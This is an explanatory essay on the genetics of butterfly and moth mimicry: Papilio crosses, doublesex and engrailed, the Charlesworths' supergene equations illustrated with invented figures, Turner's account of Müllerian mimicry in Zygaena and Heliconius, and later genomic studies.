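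The size of a mutation's effect can also depend on the rest of the genome. Another American swallowtail, *P. glaucus*, has both black and yellow females. When West and Clarke crossed it with *P. eurymedon*, they found that *P. eurymedon* carries a gene that suppresses the black form. They demonstrated similar suppressors in *P. rutulus*, *P. multicaudatus* and a Canadian race of *P. glaucus*. In those butterflies, the mutation that makes *P. glaucus* females black would have had little or no visible effect, so selection could hardly have favoured it.

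### Changes that only mimics show

Clarke and Sheppard could study modifiers within one species, the African swallowtail *Papilio dardanus*. In most of mainland Africa, its females mimic various distasteful butterflies, while the males are yellow with tails on their hind wings. According to Timmermans (2017), a single gene region determines the female pattern, with a separate version for each form. In Madagascar and the Comoro Islands, the females still look like the males.

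In Ethiopia, 60 to 80 percent of the females are yellow non-mimics and the rest are mimics. Tails presumably help a swallowtail fly, so non-mimetic females should keep them, but tails make a mimic look less like the models, which have none. Clarke and Sheppard found that the Ethiopian population contains genes that shorten the tails of mimetic females but not those of yellow females. Elsewhere on the mainland, where all the females are mimics, a different gene has removed their tails, but that gene has not spread in Ethiopia.

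Some invented numbers show why the two kinds of gene fare differently. Suppose that 30 percent of females are mimics, and that losing the tails raises a mimic's survival by 5 percent but lowers a non-mimic's by 4 percent. A gene that removes the tails of both, and that the butterflies inherit independently of the mimicry gene, changes average female survival by

0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.3 percent

and dies out. A gene that removes only the mimics' tails raises average survival by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 percent. It can spread until every butterfly has it, including non-mimics and males that never show its effect.

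These specific modifiers are the strongest evidence from the crosses for the order of events. Selection can't act on a gene that affects only mimetic females until such females exist, so the gene must have spread after mimicry began. Turner lists other specific modifiers. In *P. polytes*, whose models do have tails, Clarke and Sheppard found genes that lengthen the mimics' tails. In one form of *P. dardanus*, modifiers adjust the amount of black on the wings to match regional differences in its model, *Amauris niavius*. These modifiers support the second step of the hypothesis, but they don't show how large the first step was.

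Another set of crosses complicates the order in which the mimicry genes and their modifiers evolved. Three forms of *P. dardanus*, which mimic *A. niavius* and two races of *A. echeria*, have distinct patterns where they normally live. But when Clarke and Sheppard bred the three mimicry genes into races that lack these forms, all three produced the same pattern. Turner argues that if the *A. niavius* mimic had evolved first, and the mutation for mimicking *A. echeria* had then occurred in butterflies like these, it would not have changed the pattern predators saw, so selection would not have favoured it. He concludes that some of the modifiers that now distinguish the forms must already have been in the population when the later mutations arose.

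The inference depends on treating the foreign races as stand-ins for the ancestor, but since the races separated, they may have acquired genes that hide a difference the ancestral population would have shown. Even so, the crosses are a serious objection to the idea that every mimicry gene comes first and all its modifiers follow. A population may need to have the right modifiers already, by luck or for other reasons, before a new mutation can produce even a rough mimic.

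### A cluster of genes or one gene

Clarke and Sheppard's most striking crosses were in *P. memnon*, a tropical swallowtail with several mimetic forms. In the Royal Society's *Classic studies on mimicry in butterflies* (2015), the evolutionary biologist Brian Charlesworth describes five traits that distinguish the forms: the presence of tails, the fore wing pattern, the hind wing pattern, the colour of a patch at the base of the fore wing, and the colour of the abdomen. Butterflies inherit the five as a set, as though one gene controlled them all. Results like this had persuaded Punnett that a mimic arises fully formed.

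Occasionally, however, a butterfly had some traits from one form and the rest from another. Paired chromosomes exchange pieces when a male butterfly makes sperm, and an exchange within the mimicry region would produce such a mixture. The region must therefore contain several sites that affect different traits. Sheppard had proposed in 1959 that mimicry depends on a supergene, a group of neighbouring genes inherited as a block. On this account, the first mutation changes one trait and gives a partial resemblance, and later mutations nearby improve it. The later mutations have to be nearby because a modifier would harm any non-mimics it also affected. The Charlesworths later worked out this condition mathematically.

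The supergene is another version of the two-step hypothesis, in which the modifiers are next to the first gene. Brian Charlesworth thought the crosses were consistent with it but did not prove it, because they could not identify the sites in the DNA.

Not every mimic with several forms needs such a block. *Hypolimnas misippus* females imitate four forms of *Danaus chrysippus*. *Optix and cortex/ivory/mir-193 again* reports that independent gene regions control their forewing and hindwing patterns, and that different combinations produce the four matching forms. A new combination of forewing and hindwing patterns can therefore turn one mimic into another in *H. misippus*, whereas in *P. memnon* it produces a poor mimic.

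### *Doublesex* in *Papilio polytes*

Geneticists traced the difference between the M and A females of *P. polytes* to a stretch of chromosome with five genes, and then to one of them, *doublesex*. Deborah Charlesworth (2015), in *The status of supergenes in the 21st century*, explains how they could tell a single gene from a cluster. If selection had kept several mimicry genes linked, the unrelated genes between them would have been inherited with them, and mimics and non-mimics would carry different versions of those too. But the DNA differed greatly only at *doublesex*.

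Each of Fryer's three forms has its own version of this gene. The H version is dominant over the A version, and both are dominant over the M version, which explains the results of his crosses without a second gene. The A and H versions lie in the same inversion, a reversed section of chromosome. Its ends are identical in both versions, so the two forms share an origin. The H form appears to be much younger, which supports Poulton and Nicholson's assumption that the A pattern evolved before the H pattern.

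The genetic evidence does not support Nicholson's belief that one mutation turned the A form into the H form. Breeders have found rare females with fore wings like the H form and hind wings like the A form. Their *doublesex* gene has the first part of the H version joined to the rest of the A version, so the two versions must differ in at least two places that affect the pattern.

*Doublesex* in *P. polytes* has accumulated many changes, but it is hard to say how many of them improved the mimicry. An inversion largely prevents the mimetic and non-mimetic versions of the gene from exchanging pieces, so harmless mutations build up alongside useful ones. The M and A versions now differ at dozens of protein-coding positions, and nobody has identified the mutation that produced the first mimic or reconstructed what that mimic looked like.

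Deborah Charlesworth had helped to develop the theory of the supergene, but these results led her to favour a different sequence. A mutation in a single gene that controls wing development first produces a poor mimic, and modifiers elsewhere in the genome then improve it. Because these modifiers act only on the mimetic form, they do not harm non-mimics, so they can spread through the whole species and need not lie near the first gene. This is close to what Nicholson proposed, combined with Fisher's explanation of why later crosses would reveal only one gene. She also noted that the inversion suggests some interacting changes within the mimicry gene itself, which the mixed females confirm, so some of the refinements may lie there too.

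If mimics and non-mimics both carry the distant modifiers, comparing their DNA cannot determine how much those modifiers contributed. The direct evidence for them still comes from crosses between races, like those Clarke and Sheppard made, and there is little of it. *Penetrance interactions of colour pattern loci in the African Monarch* notes that biologists often predict modifiers of dominance, which affect how strongly one version of a gene masks another, but that well-documented examples remain rare.

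### The *engrailed* region in *Papilio dardanus*

*P. dardanus* uses a different gene. *Comparative genomics of the mimicry switch in Papilio dardanus* (Timmermans, Baxter and colleagues, 2014) narrowed its mimicry region to fewer than 500,000 DNA letters containing 24 genes. The genes are in much the same order as in the silkworm and a *Heliconius* butterfly, which is evidence against an older suggestion that selection had gathered pattern genes there from other chromosomes.

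Timmermans and colleagues then compared 97 butterflies, mostly from Kenya, looking for DNA differences that went with particular female forms. The associations centred on *engrailed*, a gene that helps to organise the early embryo. Of the 16 genes they tested, only *engrailed* had protein-coding differences that departed from what they would expect without selection. They suggested that the separate sites Clarke and Sheppard had imagined along a chromosome might all lie within this one gene.

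All 15 specimens of the form *lamborni* had an extra copy of a section of DNA that includes *engrailed* and several neighbouring genes. This duplication may be the single mutation that created the form's pattern, or it may have no effect and merely lie close to the change that did. The comparison also sampled only fragments of the genes and left out most of the DNA that regulates them.

When Deborah Charlesworth reviewed this work in 2015, nobody had found an inversion in *P. dardanus*. Geneticists have since found one in the DNA that regulates *engrailed*, and it is associated with various mimetic forms. That makes the case more like *P. polytes*, because an inversion can preserve a favourable combination of changes. The inversion could also have altered the pattern directly by disturbing the gene's regulation, in which case it might have been the first step. The evidence does not yet show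 whether mimicry in *P. dardanus* arose through one original mutation or a series of changes.

### One gene used in different ways

The gene *doublesex* determines female patterns in at least six related swallowtails. The newest comparison of this gene across species, *A shared gene but distinct dynamics regulate mimicry polymorphisms* (Sheikh, Doellman and colleagues, 2025), covers *P. lowii*, a close relative of *P. memnon*, and *P. alphenor*, a Philippine butterfly that biologists used to include in *P. polytes*. The two species last shared a common ancestor about 15 million years ago.

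In the first experiment, reducing the activity of *doublesex* in part of the hind wing of *P. lowii*, *P. memnon* and a third species made the treated patches male-like in both mimetic and non-mimetic females. Since neither kind of female normally resembles the male in these species, the gene must do more than switch mimicry on. Reducing its activity removes female colouring in general, so the experiment does not recreate the butterfly as it was just before mimicry evolved.

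In mimetic females of *P. alphenor*, *doublesex* activity rises sharply and peaks two days after the caterpillar becomes a pupa. The gene's protein at first fills the wing and later marks the future white patch. In *P. lowii*, the protein already marks the future pale bands in the last caterpillar stage, and the gene's overall activity did not differ significantly between mimetic and non-mimetic females at any stage. Of the other genes that Sheikh and colleagues found to differ in activity between the two kinds of female in *P. lowii*, 19.5 percent also differed in *P. alphenor*. This overlap is larger than expected by chance, but most of the response is specific to one species.

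The structure of the gene also differs. The mimetic version in *P. alphenor* has clearly accumulated many changes, including several new regulatory elements through which *doublesex* raises its own activity. In the *P. memnon* group, mimetic versions have no inversion, and their proteins have few or no differences from those of non-mimetic versions in the same species. Yet in *P. memnon* the mimetic version affects the colour of the abdomen as well as the wings. At least some of the traits that Clarke and Sheppard assigned to neighbouring genes may therefore depend on different parts of *doublesex*.

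Sheikh and colleagues could not determine whether *doublesex* became a mimicry gene once, in a common ancestor, or several times. If it happened once, later versions have replaced earlier ones so thoroughly that little trace of the first mutation may survive. If it happened repeatedly, changes to this gene must be an unusually easy way to produce a new female pattern, which would make a large first step more plausible. Even then, each pattern could have begun with one mutation or with several.

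## The Charlesworths' equations for the spread of a mimic

In 1975 Deborah and Brian Charlesworth calculated which mutations could have spread at each stage in the evolution of mimicry. Molecular work on *doublesex* and *engrailed*, by contrast, describes mimicry genes as they are now, after an unknown number of changes. In three papers titled *Theoretical genetics of Batesian mimicry*, published in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, the Charlesworths asked when a new, imperfect mimic spreads in a palatable species, when it stops short of replacing the old form, which later mutations can improve it, and how dominance evolves.

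Deborah Charlesworth came to the subject by chance. She was out of work after a research post in human genetics and was helping her husband, unpaid, with a computer program to check some of his equations about inversions. They found that selection favours a new inversion for preventing recombination, the exchange of pieces between paired chromosomes, only if the population stably maintains different versions of more than one gene and some combinations are more common than expected by chance. A butterfly species with both mimetic and non-mimetic females looked as if it could meet those conditions.

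The Charlesworths thought it unlikely that several suitable mutations would arise simultaneously. They therefore assumed that one mutation produces a rough mimic and later mutations improve it. Because their equations assume the two-step hypothesis, they cannot test it as a whole.

They also assumed that mimicry has a disadvantage, because mimics and their models tend to be easier to see than non-mimics. The benefit depends on how closely the mimic resembles the model, how distasteful the model is, and how common each is. The protection weakens as mimics become more common, but if the model is abundant enough, predators keep learning even when there are many mimics.

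### When a rough mimic spreads

The main results also appear in a simplified haploid version, in which each butterfly has one copy of each gene instead of two. This is not the Charlesworths' own set of equations, and the numbers are invented. Let p be the share of mimics in the population. A non-mimic has a fitness of 1, and a mimic has a fitness of

1 − c + b(1 − p)

Here c is the cost of the new appearance, including any benefit of the old pattern that the mimic has lost, and b is the benefit to a mimic that is still very rare. With c = 0.05 and b = 0.20, fitness changes as follows:

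| Share of mimics | Fitness of a mimic | Fitness of a non-mimic |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |

The first mimic does better than the non-mimics whenever b is greater than c. Sheppard's diagram showed this condition as a point on the model's slope. In the invented survival curve, the mutant at 7 failed because it gained 0.16 from resemblance but lost 0.30.

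The mimic stops spreading when the two forms have equal fitness, at

p* = 1 − c/b

which is 0.75 here. Starting from 1 percent of the population, the mimics would reach half in a little over 40 generations and then slow down. If a scarcer model cut b to 0.10, they would level off at 50 percent, and at 0.05 they could not spread at all. The lower share of mimetic *P. polytes* females on islands where the model is scarcer fits this relationship.

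In this version, a mimic with any disadvantage can never completely replace the old form, because the benefit of mimicry falls to zero when every butterfly is a mimic. If the model is abundant, however, some benefit can remain even then. Suppose 40 percent of the original benefit remained, or 0.08. Mimics would then have a fitness of 1.03 even at their most common, and the mimetic version of the gene would go to fixation, meaning that the whole population would carry it.

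The equations also leave out luck. A new mutation begins in one butterfly, which may die for reasons unrelated to its pattern. If the number of surviving offspring varies at random around the average, a mutant with a 15 percent advantage has only about a one in four chance of founding a lasting line of descendants.

Real butterflies carry two copies of most genes, so it also matters whether the mutation is dominant. If it is recessive, birds cannot select for the new pattern until a butterfly inherits two copies and shows it. Turner calls this kind of filter a sieve and illustrates it with moths in industrial areas. Mutations that darken a moth may be dominant or recessive, but the dominant ones increase faster, and most of the dark forms that have spread are dominant. The black of *P. polyxenes* and the mimetic versions of *doublesex* in *P. polytes* are also dominant, as expected if mimicry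 genes passed through the same sieve.

Dominance could also improve after the mimic appears. If mimicry is dominant and three-quarters of the females are mimics, then under random mating two-thirds of those mimics carry only one copy of the gene. If butterflies with one copy looked intermediate, many would be poor mimics, and selection would favour a modifier that made them look like butterflies with two copies.

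### Why an improvement can fail to spread

If every butterfly were a mimic, any mutation that improved a rough mimic should spread. While non-mimics remain, it may not, because it can end up in them as well. The Charlesworths assumed that it would usually make non-mimics more conspicuous without giving them any resemblance to the model.

In the haploid version, suppose that a modifier raises a mimic's fitness by g and lowers a non-mimic's by k. The benefit g is what remains after subtracting the cost of any extra conspicuousness. If the modifier is unlinked, meaning that butterflies inherit it independently of the mimicry gene, it occurs in mimics and non-mimics roughly in proportion to their numbers. Under weak selection, it spreads only if

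p*g > (1 − p*)k

With p* = 0.75 and k = 0.06, g must exceed 0.02. A modifier that improved the mimics' fitness by 0.01 would therefore disappear, although three-quarters of the population would be better off with it.

If the two genes are close together on a chromosome, the modifier can stay with the mimicry gene for many generations. Let r be the chance that recombination separates them when their carrier breeds with a butterfly of the other form. Each generation, selection multiplies the modifier's copies in mimics by 1 + g and those in non-mimics by 1 − k. Recombination then moves a share r(1 − p*) of the copies in mimics into non-mimics and a share rp* of the copies in non-mimics into mimics. Combining the two effects, a rare modifier spreads if

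g > rk(1 − p*) / [rp* + k(1 − r)]

| Recombination between the two genes | Smallest benefit g that lets the modifier spread |
|---|---|
| 50 percent (unlinked) | 0.019 |
| 20 percent | 0.015 |
| 10 percent | 0.012 |
| 5 percent | 0.008 |
| 1 percent | 0.002 |
| 0 percent | Anything above 0 |

The value for unlinked genes is slightly below 0.02 because the simpler rule ignores the small association that selection builds up between the modifier and the mimicry gene. The modifier with a benefit of 0.01 can now spread if recombination separates the genes less than about 7 percent of the time. Female butterflies do not recombine their chromosomes, so the limit for males is about twice that. With no recombination, the modifier must also arise on a chromosome that already carries the mimicry gene, or it will never get into a mimic.

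Linkage also affects what happens after the modifier spreads. An unlinked modifier with a benefit of 0.03 and the same cost of 0.06 helps mimics and harms non-mimics. As it spreads, the share of mimics rises, which favours the modifier even more. Once every butterfly has the modifier, non-mimics have a fitness of 0.94, while mimics have a fitness of 0.98 even if the whole population is mimetic. The mimicry gene and the modifier therefore both go to fixation, and the old form vanishes. By contrast, a fully linked modifier with a benefit of 0.01 replaces the original mimic but never harms the non-mimics. The improved mimic settles at 80 percent of the population, and the other 20 percent keep the old appearance.

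Turner's summary is that an unlinked modifier either becomes fixed along with the mimicry gene or fails. The haploid version allows another outcome when the harm to non-mimics is small. If g and k are both 0.01, the modifier becomes fixed but the mimics level off at 85 percent. So a species can keep its non-mimetic form and still accumulate slightly harmful modifiers elsewhere in the genome.

The Charlesworths had shown that the second step of the two-step hypothesis also happens only under certain conditions. Nicholson had argued that a better mimic only has to escape predators more often than a worse one. That is enough when a modifier affects only mimics, but if it also shows in non-mimics, its benefit to mimics must outweigh its harm to non-mimics. Even a modifier that meets this condition will usually have to arise several times before it becomes established. The unlinked modifier with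 a benefit of 0.03 starts with an average advantage of only 0.0075, which gives each new copy roughly a 1 in 70 chance of becoming established.

### How the genes came to be neighbours

When two linked genes both remain variable, recombination keeps producing bad combinations. If a fifth of the population is non-mimetic and the average recombination rate between the genes is 5 percent, about 1 percent of the chromosomes with the improved mimetic combination lose it each generation. An inversion that holds the combination together avoids this loss, so selection favours the inversion. In his essay for the Royal Society, Brian Charlesworth explained that the sites would eventually seem to be parts of a single genetic unit, even though no single mutation had changed them all.

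Turner concluded that the pattern genes in a supergene must have been fairly close together from the start. Biologists had supposed that selection could gather them from different parts of the genome, but if a distant modifier either becomes fixed or disappears, there is no lasting mixture of forms for selection to work on. Turner admitted that many people would find his conclusion improbable, even "smacking of special creation". He argued that it is improbable, and that this is why so few butterflies have a spectacular range of mimetic forms. Those few happened to have pattern genes in the right places, and biologists study them because they are spectacular. *P. memnon*, for example, has a gene for tails beside its colour genes, whereas in *P. dardanus* the gene for tails is elsewhere.

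This luck is less surprising if the sites lie within a single gene, where recombination between them is rare anyway. VanKuren et al. (2025), in *Functional genetic elements of a butterfly mimicry supergene*, note that work on mimetic butterflies has extended the idea of a supergene to several closely linked functional elements, such as stretches of DNA that regulate a gene. The equations apply unchanged, because r can be the recombination rate between two parts of a gene or between two genes.

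The inversion around *doublesex* in *P. polytes*, which is about 130,000 DNA letters long, could have spread because it kept a good combination together. But one of its ends changes the starting point of a neighbouring gene, *UXT*, which is more active in the wings of mimetic females. The inversion may therefore have altered the wing pattern, so it is only moderate evidence for the sequence of events the Charlesworths proposed. It is also hard to tell whether recombination in a region has decreased, because nobody knows the ancestral rate.

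The same reasoning fits sex chromosomes better. Plants with separate sexes often descend from plants that were both male and female. In the simplest case, one mutation stops some individuals from producing pollen, and another suppresses female function in others. A plant that inherits both mutations is sterile, so selection against that combination is as strong as it can be. In many species, large regions of the sex chromosomes have stopped recombining. In mimicry, researchers did not find the predicted block of many genes in *P. polytes* or *P. dardanus*. Deborah Charlesworth took this as a reason to doubt her assumptions about development, namely that the different parts of a mimetic pattern need different genes and that the modifiers show in every butterfly that carries them. The algebra still holds if these assumptions are wrong, but k may often be zero.

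### The tails of Ethiopian *P. dardanus*

The tail genes of *P. dardanus* include both types of modifier, a general one that removes the tails of all females and others that shorten the tails of mimics only. Between 20 and 40 percent of Ethiopian females are mimics. In the haploid version of the equations, the general gene would spread there only if its benefit to a mimic were more than 4 times its disadvantage to a non-mimic at the lower percentage, or more than 1.5 times at the higher. With the invented figures used earlier, a 5 percent benefit and a 4 percent disadvantage, more than 44 percent of females would have to be mimics for the gene to spread.

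For the genes that affect only mimics, k is zero and any benefit is enough for them to spread. This matches what Clarke and Sheppard found in Ethiopia, where these genes are present but the general one has not spread. Elsewhere on the mainland, the general gene is fixed. It may have carried mimicry to fixation with it, or it may have spread after mimicry was fixed, when no non-mimetic females were left to harm.

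The agreement is good but loose. The argument includes no measurement of how much tails benefit a non-mimic or harm a mimic. The tailless gene may also be missing because it never reached Ethiopia. But that would make it harder to explain the modifiers that act only on mimics, which the equations lead one to expect in a population where most females are not mimics.

### What the first mutation has to do

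The equations do not show that the first mutation was large. It spreads if b exceeds c, and a small change would meet this condition if it lost little of the old pattern's benefit and predators generalized widely. Fisher could have accepted the equations without giving up his gradual hypothesis. They favour a large first step only when combined with evidence of an adaptive valley.

The equations also assume that a suitable mutation occurs and that its benefit, b, is a fixed number. Crosses between swallowtails show that the benefit can depend on other genes. In butterflies with the suppressor from *P. eurymedon*, b for the black mutation of *P. glaucus* would be close to zero, however common or distasteful the model was. It would stay close to zero until the population lost the suppressor for some other reason.

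## Burnet moths and Heliconius: Turner's extension to Müllerian mimicry

The Charlesworths' equations apply to palatable species, which usually have camouflage or some other existing benefit to lose. A defended species with warning colours seems to face no such obstacle, because it is already conspicuous. If it looks a little like another defended species, predators that have learned to avoid one will sometimes avoid the other, so every small increase in likeness should help. Fisher argued in 1930 that Müllerian mimicry could evolve this way, and the usual view became that Batesian mimicry evolves in two steps and Müllerian mimicry gradually.

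Turner accepted the gradual account of Müllerian mimicry for species that start out fairly similar, but he noted that Fisher had never ruled out large mutations. The entomologist Valerio Sbordoni and his colleagues found that a distasteful moth had become a mimic through large mutations. The gradual view was so firmly established that they described the moth as a mixture of Batesian and Müllerian. Turner thought it was an ordinary Müllerian mimic, and that many others had also needed a large mutation.

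### Why defended species may need a jump

Turner pictured a large number of defended species with many different patterns. Species that birds sometimes confused would converge, and those with patterns in between would join one cluster or another, much as a cloud of gas condenses into planets. Eventually there would be a few mimicry rings, so different that birds never confused them. An insect whose pattern then changed slightly toward another ring's would gain no protection from the resemblance, and birds that knew its old pattern would find it harder to recognise. An adaptive valley would therefore separate the two warning patterns, although neither hides the insect.

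The long-winged defended butterflies of the South American rainforest belong mostly to five mimicry rings. The rings look very distinct to people, and Turner thought they probably do to birds as well. All five occur across the American tropics, with some regional variation, which suggests that they have coexisted for a long time without merging. Turner's argument requires only that the rings are stable and that birds can tell them apart, so he did not insist on his account of how they formed.

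A mutation can carry an insect from one mimicry ring to another, but selection favours the mutant only if its new pattern is better protected than the old one. Turner's rule is therefore that the less protected species jumps toward the pattern of the better protected one. The entomologist F. A. Dixey had pointed out in 1909 that a species' protection depends on both how distasteful it is and how common it is.

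Suppose that birds kill 100 butterflies while learning each warning pattern, and that one mimicry ring has 1,000 members and another has 9,000. The risk is 10 percent in the small ring and about 1.1 percent in the large one. A mutant from the small ring that birds always took for a member of the large ring would reduce its risk by almost nine-tenths, while a mutant going the other way would face nine times its former risk.

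The first likeness will usually be imperfect. Let q be the chance that birds take the mutant for a member of the large ring, and suppose that they otherwise kill it half the time because its pattern is unfamiliar. Its risk is then

1.1q + 50(1 − q) percent

which is below 10 percent only if q is greater than about 0.82. If the small ring had only 400 members, its own risk would be 25 percent, and q would need to be only a little over 0.51. The figures are invented and leave out differences in taste, but they show that a poorly protected species can gain from a cruder first likeness.

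After the jump, smaller changes refine the resemblance. In Batesian mimicry, selection favours models that look less like the mimic. Two defended species both benefit from a closer match, so both may change, but the rarer or more palatable one changes faster and further. If one species is very rare, almost all the change occurs in that species.

### The burnet moth

Turner's best case was the burnet moth *Zygaena ephialtes*, which Sbordoni's group had studied. In northern Europe it shares a pattern with other distasteful members of its genus, but in much of southern Europe it resembles *Amata phegea*, a defended moth from another family. The northern pattern is almost certainly older.

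Crosses between northern and southern moths showed that two unlinked genes account for most of the difference. A colour gene changes red to yellow, and a pattern gene enlarges the dark areas and turns most of the spots white. Both mutations are very unlikely to have occurred at once and produced a near-perfect mimic, so one probably came first.

If the colour had changed first, the burnet would have been bright yellow and looked nothing like *A. phegea*. With the pattern changed first, it would have resembled *A. phegea* fairly well, except for a red stripe on its abdomen and some small red marks near the thorax. Experiments with caged birds showed that this red form is an adequate mimic. An unusual wild population consists entirely of the red form, and its moths change their posture to match whichever species is flying at the time, *A. phegea* or the other burnets. Turner regarded this as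 very good evidence that wild birds treat the form as a mimic of both, and he considered it about as certain as anything in evolutionary biology that the pattern changed before the colour.

The behaviour is indirect evidence about birds, but it agrees with the cage experiments. The inference also depends on each mutation having spread because of its effect on predators. If yellow had spread for some other reason, the colour could have changed first.

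The colour change also illustrates Turner's distinction between two meanings of "major". The colour gene is major in the sense that a geneticist can easily follow it through a cross. But the pattern gene had already turned most of the spots white, leaving only a few small marks to recolour, so the change was probably minor to a bird.

It is less clear that the moth crossed a valley. Turner suggested that the red form kept some protection from its resemblance to the other burnets, because the ranges over which birds generalize from the two patterns overlap slightly. If they do, moths with a weaker version of the pattern change might have survived well too. Dryja, who carried out some of the crosses, believed that the pattern gene was two neighbouring genes, because a few moths had only part of the new pattern. If so, the large first step could have been two smaller ones. But Dryja never published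 all the data, and military action destroyed the specimens.

The direction of the change fits Turner's rule, although *Z. ephialtes* may be the more distasteful species. *A. phegea* is far more common in undisturbed habitats in Italy, and Sbordoni and his colleagues argued that this outweighs any difference in taste. Judging from its classification, *A. phegea* has probably changed little or not at all in response, as expected when a rare species evolves to resemble a common one.

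### *Heliconius* at Faro and in the breeding cage

*Heliconius hermathena* lives in scattered colonies in the Amazon basin. In most of them it has its own pattern of yellow bars and red patches, and is not a mimic. Turner thought it was too different from the other *Heliconius* in those places for any single mutation to start mimicry. Near Faro, on the Amazon, the local forms of *H. melpomene* and *H. erato* happen to differ from it only in lacking the yellow bars. A gene that largely removes the bars has become common in *H. hermathena* there, and most of these *H. hermathena* are quite good mimics.

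Faro is the clearest example of a first step, because the old and new forms still live together and differ by one gene. The step depended on the available models, because the same mutation elsewhere would produce a butterfly that resembled nothing familiar. Faro is not evidence of a fitness valley, however, because nobody has shown that butterflies with narrower or fainter bars would survive less well than those with full bars. The mimicry is also already good enough that there may be little left to refine.

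Crosses between races of *H. melpomene* provide better evidence of refinement. The Amazonian races have narrow red rays on the hind wing, and the eastern Brazilian race has none. A single dominant allele produces the rays. When breeders put this allele into butterflies with a mostly eastern Brazilian genome, the rays were much wider. Turner concluded that the Amazonian races have other genes that narrow the rays, which improves their likeness to *H. erato* and several other species. The wide rays are more likely to be the original form than the result of widening genes that the eastern race acquired, because they look rather like markings on two close relatives, *H. cydno* and *H. ethilla*.

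Naisbit, Jiggins and Mallet (2003), in *Mimicry: developmental genes that contribute to speciation*, found a similar mixture of large and small effects in crosses between *H. melpomene* and *H. cydno*. These sister species belong to different mimicry rings in Panama, where *H. melpomene* resembles *H. erato* and *H. cydno* resembles *H. sapho*. The hybrid females were sterile, so they mated hybrid males back to each parent species. They identified ten genes, about half with a large effect, and several traits that varied continuously.

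Some of the smaller differences are obviously useful for mimicry. *H. melpomene* has a pale underside to its red forewing band, a short red line at the base of the forewing and red spots at the base of the hind wing, and *H. erato* shares all three. These details would do little to make a butterfly with the pattern of *H. cydno* look like *H. erato*, so they probably spread after larger changes had produced a rough likeness. Steady refinement does not explain other differences, such as the brown, forceps-shaped mark under the hind wing of *H. cydno*, which contributes nothing to its mimicry.

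Turner also tried to work out the history of the *Heliconius* races from dominance. New mutations that spread are usually dominant, so he took the recessive version of each pattern gene to be the older one. The family trees he built had a few large changes on every branch. But Naisbit and colleagues found that in hybrids with one copy of the gene for a white hindwing margin, another gene determined whether the margin was white, grey or nearly invisible. If dominance evolves this easily, it is a poor guide to which version came first.

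### How much of the pattern one gene controls

Early crosses suggested that many genes control *Heliconius* patterns. By the 1980s, breeders had described 22 in *H. erato* and 17 in *H. melpomene*. In *Multi-Allelic Major Effect Genes Interact with Minor Effect QTLs* (2013), Papa, Kapan and colleagues crossed four very different races of *H. erato* with a close relative, *H. himera*, and examined 1,271 offspring. They traced most of the variation to three regions of the genome. The region around the gene *optix* controls red, and the region around *WntA* controls much of the shape of the black areas on the forewing. A third region, on another chromosome, affects yellow and white markings, mainly on the hind wing. Several genes on the older list turned out to be different versions of the same gene.

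Papa and colleagues then measured the patterns of 88 offspring from one cross and looked for other regions with smaller effects. The *optix* region alone explained 42 percent of the variation in the amount of red on the forewing band. Adding regions on other chromosomes and their interactions with *optix* raised the total to 88 percent. The *WntA* region explained about a third of the variation in the size of the band's central patch, and four regions together explained 63 percent.

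This resembles the pattern the two-step hypothesis predicts, with a few major genes and scattered modifiers, and Papa and colleagues interpreted it that way. But 88 offspring are too few to distinguish one gene from several closely linked ones, and small crosses tend to overestimate the effects they detect. A region may also affect patch size without selection having acted on it to improve mimicry.

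Morris, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The genetic architecture of adaptation*, studied *H. melpomene* with a denser genetic map. They crossed a race from Peru, which has rays and an unbroken forewing band, with one from Suriname, which has no rays and a broken band. They mapped the genes in two families, one from matings between hybrids and the other from matings of hybrids back to the Suriname race. The main regions explained the following percentages of the variation:

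| Trait | Main region | Hybrids mated together | Hybrids mated to Suriname race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rays present or absent | *optix* | 61 | 75 |
| Forewing band broken or whole | *WntA* | 20 | 75 |
| Shade of red or orange at the forewing base | Chromosome 13 | 24 | 4 |

The same region could explain a fifth of the variation in one family and three-quarters in another. These percentages depend on what else varies in the family and on how the experimenters score the trait, so they do not measure how far a mutation once moved the butterfly toward its model.

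Morris and colleagues also looked for genes that affect the amount of red on rayed hind wings, which might include the ray-narrowing genes that Turner had inferred. Apart from *optix*, they found two candidate regions, on chromosomes 1 and 12. Each appeared in only one family, and the team considered the evidence for both only suggestive. Nobody had located the modifiers with confidence, though they may exist.

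### Large early steps without a valley

Even accurate measurements would not show whether there had been a fitness valley, because the first steps of adaptation should tend to be the largest even when a population climbs a smooth slope to a single peak, as the geneticist H. Allen Orr showed in 1998.

Fisher had argued that small mutations are more likely than large ones to be improvements. But Motoo Kimura later pointed out that a slightly beneficial mutation usually dies out by chance, so the mutations that succeed are often larger than Fisher expected. Orr followed a population through a series of such mutations, known as an adaptive walk. A large change can be an improvement when the population is far from the fitness peak, but would overshoot when it is close. The average size of the successful mutations therefore falls roughly exponentially during the walk, with a few large ones followed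 by many small ones.

Suppose a population starts 10 units from the best appearance and each successful mutation covers 40 percent of the remaining distance. The steps are 4, 2.4, 1.44, 0.86 and so on, and survival improves at every one. If a breeder then crosses the original form with the final one, and the genes are unlinked and their effects add up, each gene contributes to the variation among the grandchildren in proportion to the square of its effect. The first gene therefore explains about 64 percent of the genetic variation, although it covered only 40 percent of the distance and the population never passed through a valley of lower survival.

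If there is a valley, the first mutation must be large enough to cross it, whereas on the smooth slope of Orr's theory a smaller one would also have been beneficial. Telling the two apart requires knowing how well intermediate insects survive. Naisbit and colleagues thought that mimicry had probably evolved in two steps, but conceded that the sizes of the gene effects are weak evidence for or against a valley. Papa and colleagues, and later Morris and colleagues, described their results as consistent with both Orr's theory and the two-step hypothesis.

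### Traces of selection in the genome

Genomes can also show whether a pattern gene has changed recently under strong selection. In a selective sweep, a beneficial mutation spreads quickly and carries the neighbouring DNA with it, leaving a stretch of chromosome with unusually little variation. Moest, Van Belleghem and colleagues (2020), in *Selective sweeps on novel and introgressed variation shape mimicry loci*, looked for sweeps around four colour genes in nearly 600 *Heliconius* from 53 populations.

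Among *H. melpomene* and its relatives, all 31 populations tested had signs of a sweep near the gene *cortex*, which lies in the region for yellow and white markings. Signs also appeared near *optix* in 26 populations and near *WntA* in 24, but near *aristaless* in only 7. The low count for *aristaless* makes sense if predators caused the sweeps, since this gene only switches pale markings between yellow and white, a change birds may hardly notice. Comparison regions elsewhere in the genome had few sweeps.

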